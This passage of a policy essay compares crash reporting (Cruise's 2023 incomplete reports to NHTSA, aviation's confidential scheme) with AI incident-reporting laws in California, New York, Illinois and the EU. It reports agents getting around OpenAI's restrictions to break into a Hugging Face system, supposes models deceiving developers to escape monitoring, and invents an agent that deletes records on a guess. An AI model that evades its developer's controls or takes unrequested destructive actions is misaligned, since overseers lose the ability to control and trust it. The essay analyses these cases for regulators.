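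The rule makes it harder for a company to argue that it need not report a crash. A crash still counts if the system handed control back to the driver two seconds before impact, because the system was on within the last 30 seconds. Whether a crash counts does not depend on who was at fault. The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash, even from a news story or a lawsuit, "regardless of whether the manufacturer has verified those facts". A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

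At least one executive now objects that the word "crash" prejudges the event, as campaigners said of "accident". In *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*, Marsh (2026), chief executive of the small company Robo Shepherd, told NHTSA that "crash" is a "loaded term" because it covers events that a manufacturer can't influence, such as another driver hitting a stationary car from behind. He wanted companies to report "safety incidents" in which the automated system "contributed to, failed to prevent, or could have mitigated the event".

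His complaint about the statistics is fair, because a count that includes cars hit while standing still is a poor measure of how well those cars drive. But under his definition, the manufacturer would have to judge its own system's part in a crash before deciding whether to report it. NHTSA kept its wording, explaining in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it wanted a "broad and objective" definition that limits "subjective judgment calls" by companies. It added that it uses the reports to find defects, not to rank manufacturers.

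Marsh also proposed counting near misses and successful avoidance. NHTSA declined because of the extra work for companies, which already send it an estimated 9,574 reports and updates a year. Its order therefore leaves out close calls of the kind that aviation's definition of "incident" includes, even though they may point to a risk of future crashes.

Reports that use fixed categories still contain errors. NHTSA found that companies had listed Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa, although the order defines both. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the 2025 version of the order for no longer requiring some reports and doing too little about crashes that companies fail to report. NHTSA has rejected calls for outside verification because it would delay the first report. Instead, it compares the reports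 with police records, news stories and customers' complaints.

NHTSA now runs the reporting form and the manufacturer fills it in, whereas in 1924 newspaper reporters filled in a form run by the car makers' trade body. The manufacturer also writes the narrative, a free-text description of what happened, and can ask NHTSA to withhold parts of it from the public as confidential business information.

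### Cruise in San Francisco

In October 2023, Cruise, a self-driving taxi company mostly owned by General Motors, made its mistake in the narrative part of its crash reporting. At that time, NHTSA required companies to file a first report within one day of hearing about a crash and an update on the tenth day. Companies had to describe "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on the form.

- **2 October, 9:29 pm.** A woman had entered a crosswalk at the corner of 5th and Market Streets against a red light when a Nissan hit her and drove off. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car with no driver, which braked, hit her and stopped. It did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.
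- **3 October, 3:45 am.** A Cruise engineer told colleagues in the company's emergency chat channel that the car had moved after hitting her. More than 100 employees, some of them senior, knew about the dragging before the day's meetings with officials.
- **3 October, morning.** Cruise staff described the crash to NHTSA on a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical problems stopped that part from playing.
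- **3 October, afternoon.** Cruise filed its one-day report, which left out the dragging. It had sent NHTSA the full video earlier that day.
- **11 October.** Cruise filed its ten-day report, which also left out the dragging.
- **3 November.** Cruise described the dragging to NHTSA in a report for the first time.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and General Motors, and Cruise (2024) filed the findings with a California regulator that January. Cruise's leaders became "fixated" on correcting early news stories that had blamed the Cruise car alone and had not mentioned the Nissan. At 1:22 a.m., one executive wanted to show regulators a short clip first, to "establish clear fault of human driver". In its own account, published three weeks later, the company called the event a "hit-and-run incident", which describes only what the Nissan's driver did.

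Cruise's account of the Nissan was true, and San Francisco police also found the Nissan's driver most at fault. But Cruise left out its own car's mistake, which was dragging someone 20 feet. The Pittsburgh employers had similarly left out their own mistakes when a worker really had been careless.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's staff had meant to let the "video speak for itself", and that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Sending NHTSA the video counts in Cruise's favour, because a company trying to hide the dragging would have had reason to withhold the footage. But only one of the video's nine camera views showed the dragging, and Quinn Emanuel's lawyers had not interviewed any regulators. The lawyers also heard second-hand that an employee had said "we dodged a bullet" after California's Department of Motor Vehicles failed to notice the dragging.

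Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. This admission is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' conclusion, although companies sometimes admit charges to avoid a trial.

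The penalties came from four authorities:

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles, October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
| California Public Utilities Commission, 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million, a plan to improve its reporting, and at least two years of extra reports on its operations |
| Federal prosecutors, November 2024 | $500,000, and prosecution if it breaks a three-year agreement |

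Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports the fine from the Public Utilities Commission. The fines total about $2.1 million, which is little for a company of that size, and losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise also stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars to change their software.

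The definition of "crash" worked, since Cruise filed on time and never disputed that it had to report. But the definition did not ensure that the report was complete. SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) quotes NHTSA as saying it discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested. The instruction to describe "post-crash details" also mattered, because without it Cruise could have argued that the crash ended when the car first stopped.

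NHTSA's *Consent Order* addresses how Cruise wrote its reports. Cruise reviewed its earlier reports and found four more, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries, that needed extra detail about what the automated system had done. NHTSA required the company to plan how it would present facts so that future reports describe the "role or performance" of that system.

### Blame and silence

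Cruise's penalties prompt an objection to the whole approach, which is that people may stop making reports if reports lead to punishment. The objection is strongest for near misses, which leave no wreckage and are often witnessed only by the person who made the mistake. A pilot who expects to lose a licence will not report the mistake, and the next pilot will make it too. On this view, using words like "fault" and "negligence" on a reporting form does harm even when they are accurate.

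In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, came down too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, responded with a scheme for reporting mistakes without penalty. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could ground them, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over their licences, took over the collecting. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

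1. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who makes or notices a mistake sends NASA a report.
2. NASA's staff remove the name and anything else that could identify the sender. They return the slip with the name on it, which the sender can keep as proof.
3. NASA warns the industry about urgent hazards and adds the anonymous report to a public database.
4. The FAA doesn't use the report to punish the sender. If it learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the sender reported within ten days, had not broken the rule deliberately and had no violation in the previous five years.

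The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA forwards those reports, with names attached, to the Justice Department or the NTSB. A pilot can therefore safely report nearly hitting a mountain, but a crash leads to a full investigation. In this system, too, an event that counts as an "accident" gets more scrutiny.

This is a good answer to the objection because it shows that a regulator can promise not to punish one kind of report and still enforce the law against everyone else. But reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports about a hazard doesn't show how common it is. The scheme also can't show whether gentler wording would encourage people to come forward, because the FAA changed the consequences of reporting as well as the wording of the form, and pilots had good reason to care more about the consequences.

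The protection is also meant for individuals who admit mistakes, so it would not have suited Cruise as a company. Cruise had a legal duty to report a crash that had badly injured someone, and it employed lawyers and government-relations staff to deal with regulators. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved, and the photographs were in Cruise's database by 2:23 that morning. NHTSA might have learned of the dragging sooner if Cruise's engineers and contractors had been able to report it confidentially. Cruise would still have been liable for what it left out of its own report.

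## Defining AI incidents before they happen

Three US states and the European Union have already decided by law which AI failures a company must report. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties, one for AI systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment and one for the most capable general-purpose models. All four laws call a reportable event an "incident", but they set very different thresholds for what counts as one.

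In 1924 a trade body designed the form newspapers used to report crashes. For AI, governments wrote the definitions, and wrote them before most of the harm had happened. But the developer is still the first to decide whether an event meets the definition, describes the event in its own words, and can expect that the public will never read the report.

### What the three states require

The state laws share one definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four kinds of event, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian law in a database of AI legislation, gives in full:

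1. Someone steals, changes or gets into a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result. (The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and whoever has them can run the model.)
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

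A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

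The laws apply only to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. California gives the developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from when the developer either decides that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours, but uses only the second test. All three states require developers to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger.

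The states' reporting forms must cover the same four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. None of the three laws requires a field for the cause.

### The European rules

Article 73 of the AI Act covers the providers of "high-risk" AI systems, roughly those that help to make important decisions about people or that keep a dangerous product safe. A provider must report a "serious incident", in which a system leads directly or indirectly to harm. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, a copy of the article with its definitions, lists the harms:

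- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or, in the words of the European Commission's *Article 73*, "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and within 15 days at most. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73*, the limit drops to ten days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach of the rules.

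The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, has made it hard to say when this duty begins. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new start dates for the rules on high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for safety parts in products such as machines. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering only chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the Act, and the duty is in Article 73, which is in chapter IX. Article 73 therefore seems to have applied since August 2026, as the EU first planned. Because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply yet, it probably binds hardly anybody until December 2027.

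The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. It covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. A voluntary code of practice explains how a developer can comply. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, sets out the code's deadlines: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The developer then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

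The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, cannot require anyone to report AI incidents. It published definitions in 2024 and a common reporting framework in 2025 so that governments could compare their records. It defines an AI "incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and an AI "hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

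| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice | California, New York, Illinois | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Little effect before December 2027 | In use, voluntary | California in force; the others from 1 January 2027 | In use, voluntary |
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Harm from stolen weights, loss of control or a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment |
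| Causal link | Direct or indirect; reasonable likelihood is enough | Direct or indirect; reasonable suspicion is enough | The event must cause or result in the harm; deception needs no harm | Direct or indirect |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the others | None |
| Who classifies first | The provider | The developer | The developer | Whoever records the event |
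| Near misses | Not covered | Only as background to a serious incident | Only deception of the developer | Covered, as "hazards" |
| Public? | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | Reports closed; anonymous yearly summaries | Yes, in a database built from news reports |

The American definition is far narrower than the others. If an AI system wrongly cut off a town's water for a week, that could count as a serious incident in Europe, but in California it would count only if loss of control harmed somebody or the damage was catastrophic. California's legislators made the definition narrow deliberately, writing that they wanted to track "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies. Other laws already deal with ordinary damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* nevertheless lists the threshold of fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage among the law's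 limitations.

### Blaming chance and the user under the new laws

Under the states' definition, harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if the risk was "foreseeable", which gives a developer room to blame chance. Suppose a model acting without human supervision disables several hospitals' computers by a method nobody had thought of, and sixty patients die. Its developer could argue that the risk was not foreseeable. The state would have a good reply, since the law itself names unsupervised cyberattacks as a danger, and the deaths might also count as loss of control. But the parties would be arguing about foresight before anyone had to file a report. Aviation's definition of an accident avoids that argument because it depends on deaths, injuries and damage.

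New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm, which could include a user or bad luck. The clause doesn't excuse anyone from reporting, and a developer could make the same argument in court without it. Still, legislators chose to put the developer's defence into a law about reporting. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, by the New York lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025), describes the governor's changes as letting companies "qualify their liability by hedging about what was within their control". The Illinois act has no such clause.

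None of these laws excludes misuse outright. The states could hardly have excluded it, because a model would help make a nerve gas only if a user wanted to make one. But a company might still treat misuse as a reason not to report. OpenAI argued in court that Adam Raine's death was due partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. A European provider that took this view of a death might decide that its system had not led to it, and so not report it. The words "directly or indirectly" ought to prevent that, because a system can still be an indirect cause when a user misuses it. The states would probably not require a report of such a death, since nobody had stolen the model or lost control of it.

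### The developer decides first

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of the Californian definition. Assume that OpenAI's models were above the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. The break-in killed and injured nobody, and nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion. That leaves deception, and three phrases would decide the matter:

- **"Deceptive techniques against the frontier developer".** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and took over an internal system. Getting past a control isn't always the same as deceiving the people who set it, and the law doesn't define deception.
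- **"Outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".** OpenAI was running an evaluation designed to bring out hacking, but not hacking of another company.
- **"Materially increased catastrophic risk".** Seven hundred agents breaking into a company together looks like evidence of this, but the law gives no measure of it.

OpenAI could have concluded in good faith that it had nothing to report to California, or it could have filed a report as a precaution. A member of the public can't find out which through a records request, because the law exempts these reports from disclosure.

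Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state will have to enforce the law through "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions". This is a little too pessimistic, because the state must also let any member of the public report an incident. Officials must review developers' reports, however, but only "may" review the public's. Passers-by can see the wreck after a car crash, but the only evidence that a model deceived its developer may be on the developer's own computers.

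Europe's causal test creates a similar difficulty. The EU defines a serious incident as one that the AI system led to, so a provider has to judge the cause before it knows whether it must report. NHTSA rejected this kind of test for automated cars. The EU softens the problem by accepting a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, so a provider can't wait for proof, although it can still decide that a link is unlikely.

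Illinois comes closest to requiring an outside check on incident reports. From 2028, its act requires the largest developers to pay for a yearly independent audit, and the auditor can't have a financial interest in the company. But the audit covers the act's section on safety plans, not its section on incident reports. An auditor could check whether the developer had a procedure for identifying incidents and followed it, without having to judge whether a particular report was complete. The act sets a stricter standard for federal law, allowing developers to follow a federal reporting law instead only if that law requires independent audits of incident reporting.

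### A threshold that has already aged

The figure of 10²⁶ calculations was meant to pick out the most advanced models. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer. A forum user pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the figure includes the later stages of training, which the state laws also count. Another user replied that Anthropic's most powerful models had probably used more.

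Most of the year's Claude models are therefore not "frontier models" under any of the three laws. If one of them deceived Anthropic to escape monitoring, Anthropic would have no duty to tell the states. California and Illinois only "encourage" developers to report incidents with smaller models. The same models could easily fall under the EU's lower threshold, so Anthropic might have to report some incidents to the EU that it doesn't have to report to California.

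This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Legislators picked a number that anyone could check in principle, and developers then found ways to train strong models with less computing. California planned for this by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The law doesn't require the department to review the definition of a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their laws in yearly reports, but the first are due in 2028 and 2029.

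### The short and plain statement

Cruise's crash report was incomplete even though NHTSA asked on its form for details of what happened after the crash. The states give no such instructions for their "short and plain statement". A developer could write "On 3 March a frontier model circumvented monitoring controls during internal use". That sentence is short and plain, but it leaves out who set up the controls, who noticed earlier warnings and who decided to carry on.

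In all three states, a developer that later learns more "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to. The EU's code of practice is better here because it requires updates until the developer has resolved the incident.

Outsiders will see very little of what developers write. CalMatters (2025) reported that California will share incident reports with legislators and the governor, but that even these copies may have gaps where a company claims a trade secret. The public will get anonymous, combined information once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If a state reviews only three incidents in a year, a summary that must not identify a company can't include much detail about any of them. Newspaper readers in the 1920s similarly saw the NACC's totals but not the completed forms. Now, however, public officials hold the forms and can pass them to other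 agencies.

### Proposals for fuller forms

Several organisations have proposed more detailed forms. The European Commission consulted on draft guidance for Article 73 and a draft reporting form until November 2025. According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, the form has five sections, beginning with administrative information, data about the system and data about the incident. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026. Under Article 73, a provider can send an incomplete first report but must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that would spoil the evidence. This last rule would suit AI well, because a developer can change or delete a model far more easily than a car maker can hide a wrecked car.

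The code of practice for general-purpose models requires more detail about causes. A developer has to report the chain of events and analyze the root cause, including the instructions the model received and any safeguards that failed. It also has to report patterns it had noticed beforehand, such as near misses. The singular "root cause" is risky for the same reason as NHTSA's single "critical reason". The code doesn't list the decision to release the model as a separate item, although an honest account of the chain of events would include it.

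The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria, covering the harm, the people affected, the economic setting and the system's data, model and task. It works well for comparing events across countries but is less useful for finding out what a company knew, because the OECD's database relies on news reports.

The proposal that best fits AI agents is *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan. It sorts causes into three types:

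- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent, such as dangerous material in its training data.
- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, such as a web page with hidden instructions that hijack the agent.
- **Cognitive factors** are errors in the agent's own processing, such as misunderstanding a request.

Ezell and his colleagues also want developers to keep activity logs and details of the tools an agent used, so that investigators can ask for them. Without those records, nobody could tell whether the agent misunderstood a request or was hijacked. But an investigator who concluded only that the agent misunderstood would be repeating the mistake of crash reports that blamed only the driver. It would be useful to ask next why the developer let the agent delete anything based on a guess.

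### The objections

The most ordinary objection is to duplicate reporting. A bank in the EU must already report major computer failures under a separate law, and would not want to describe the same failure twice. The draft guidance would largely avoid this duplication. A&O Shearman, another law firm, explains that AI systems in financial services need an additional report under the AI Act only where fundamental rights are involved, for example if a system turns down loans in a discriminatory way. That saves work, but the form designed for AI would leave out many failures of banks' AI systems.

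Companies also fear that a form will become evidence against them. If a developer writes "our testers warned us in January," an opposing lawyer can use it to argue that the company knew of the danger. Honest reporting does carry this risk. The AI laws include part of aviation's solution, a confidential channel for individuals. Illinois, for instance, protects employees with safety duties who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. A developer's fear of being sued is a weaker reason for leaving out warnings, because those are the facts a regulator most needs.

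The security objection is stronger for AI than it was for cars. A full account of how an agent broke out of its test environment could help somebody else's agent do the same. The state laws already require a developer that blacks out part of its published safety plan to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years. Legislators could apply the same rule to incident reports instead of withholding them from the public entirely.

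The last objection is that it is too early to fix definitions. DLA Piper (2025) reported broad criticism from industry that many terms in the EU's definition are vague or undefined. The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations is precise, but it may soon miss most of the models it was meant for. Orrick adds that the lack of technical standards helped delay the EU's rules for high-risk systems.

This is a good argument against making a classification permanent, but it gives little reason to avoid collecting facts. A record of what an agent deleted, who released the agent and who had complained will still be accurate after a legislature changes the meaning of "incident". A form can record these facts separately from the classification, so that officials can revise the classification later, as they did for Fukushima.

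### An invented case

Suppose a recruitment agency in Lyon uses an AI agent to sort job applications. A developer in California built the agent on its own frontier model and released it in February 2028. On 6 June 2028, the agency's office manager types "Clear out the old candidates." She means people who applied for jobs that have since been filled. The agent instead deletes the records of all 2,400 people who applied more than a year ago, including 310 who were still being considered for a job.

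The agency had turned off its daily backups to save money. In January, the developer's testers had found that the agent guessed what unclear deletion requests meant in 7 of 50 trials instead of asking. A product manager released the agent anyway and planned to add a confirmation step in the summer. Two other customers had complained about unwanted deletions in April and May.

**Under California's SB 53** this isn't a critical safety incident, so the developer doesn't have to report it. Nobody died or was injured, the loss is far below $1 billion, and the agent didn't deceive anyone. Even if it had told the manager that all the records were safe, the incident wouldn't qualify, because the law covers only deception of the developer.

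**Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act** the answer is uncertain. The agent is high-risk because systems that sort job applications are on the Act's list of sensitive uses. If it had come out in November 2027, before the new start date, the high-risk rules would apply only if the developer later modified it substantially. It came out in February 2028, so the developer has to consider each harm the Act lists. The deletion caused no death and did not disrupt infrastructure. The records were valuable to the agency, but it is unclear whether losing them is "serious harm to property". Some applicants lost the chance of a job and all of them lost personal data, so a lawyer could argue that the deletion breached laws protecting fundamental rights, though another could call it an ordinary software fault.

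If the agent had instead taken "old" to mean the candidates' age and deleted everyone over 55, the agency would probably have broken age discrimination law, and the deletion would much more clearly be a serious incident. The manager's instruction, the developer's decisions and the missing backup would all be the same, so the classification would depend on the result, as it does in aviation.

If the developer reports the incident, the report goes to the EU's AI Office, which according to Orrick now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If the developer doesn't report it, the only official report may come from its customer, the agency. Under EU data protection law, the agency is responsible for the applicants' data and may have to notify a regulator of the loss within 72 hours. The agency knows about the instruction and the backups but not about the testers'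 warning or the other customers' complaints, so if it accurately reported what it knew, it would put most of the blame on itself.

### A form for the same case

The form below is an illustration that no regulator uses. The right-hand column shows which step of the 1924 news service each field guards against. In that service, the NACC supplied blank forms (step 1), reporters filled them in (step 2), the NACC drew its own conclusions about blame (step 3), and it sent statistics and safety proposals back to the papers (step 4).

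| Field | Entry for the invented case | Step it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| **What happened**, naming who or what acted in every sentence | The developer's agent deleted 2,400 applicants' records on 6 June 2028. The office manager noticed the next morning. By 20 June the agency had rebuilt 1,500 records from old emails. | Step 3. The NACC's tally put a driver's misjudgement under the pedestrian's "physical disability". |
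| **Cause: training** | Not known. The developer is checking whether training rewarded the agent for finishing tasks without asking questions. | Step 1. The industry designed the form, and its list of causes had no place for a maker's decisions unless the car was defective. |
| **Cause: testing** | Testers found the fault in 7 of 50 trials. The developer had set no limit for an acceptable result. | Step 1 |
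| **Cause: release decision** | A product manager released the agent before the confirmation step was ready. | Step 1 |
| **Cause: customer set-up** | The agency had turned off daily backups. | Step 1 |
| **Cause: user instruction** | "Clear out the old candidates" had at least three possible meanings. | Step 1 |
| **Earlier warnings**, with dates and what people did about them | January: testers told the product manager, who postponed the repair. April and May: two customers complained, and support staff closed both complaints. | Step 2. Reporters could find out what happened in the street, but seldom what a manufacturer already knew. |
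| **Who supplied each answer** | Developer: training, testing, release, warnings. Agency: backups, instruction, recovery. | Step 2. One person filled in the whole form. |
| **Classification**, with every revision | Developer, 9 June: not a serious incident. AI Office, 14 July: serious incident, because 310 people lost a fair chance of a job. | Step 3. Nobody outside the industry could change the NACC's conclusions. |
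| **Publication** | The AI Office publishes the form after 90 days without personal names, and lists anything else it has removed. | Step 4. The papers got back totals, together with the industry's own proposals. |

As with the boxes in Haddon's matrix, whoever fills in the form has to write something in each of the five cause fields. "Not known" is an acceptable answer. For the training field, for example, an investigator may need months to find out what a model learned, and requiring an earlier answer would produce guesses.

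Listing several causes can also excuse everybody. Rohin Shah made this point about "structural" explanations of AI risk, and a developer could do the same with the form by ticking all five causes and calling the deletion a complicated event with many contributors. The entries therefore have to describe what particular people did. Writing "A product manager released the agent before the confirmation step was ready" makes it harder to avoid responsibility than writing "release process". The form could give that person's job without a name, because its purpose is to identify the decision, not to punish an employee who may have been following the company's schedule.

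The form doesn't divide the blame. A reader might reasonably give the agency a good share of it for working without backups, and the form gives that fact as much space as the testers' warning. It also includes the user's instruction, because it was ambiguous and other customers can learn from that.

A developer could still leave the field for earlier warnings empty, much as Cruise left the dragging out of its report. The regulator would need the power to ask for test results and customers' complaints, a penalty for leaving them out, and a way for testers to report directly. These measures might cost more than the lost records were worth in an event as small as this one. The regulator could ask for a one-page version in most cases and keep the full form for serious incidents, but it would have to decide which cases were serious before it had seen the warnings. Including the warnings on the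 short version would mostly solve this problem, and in the invented case they take up only two lines.
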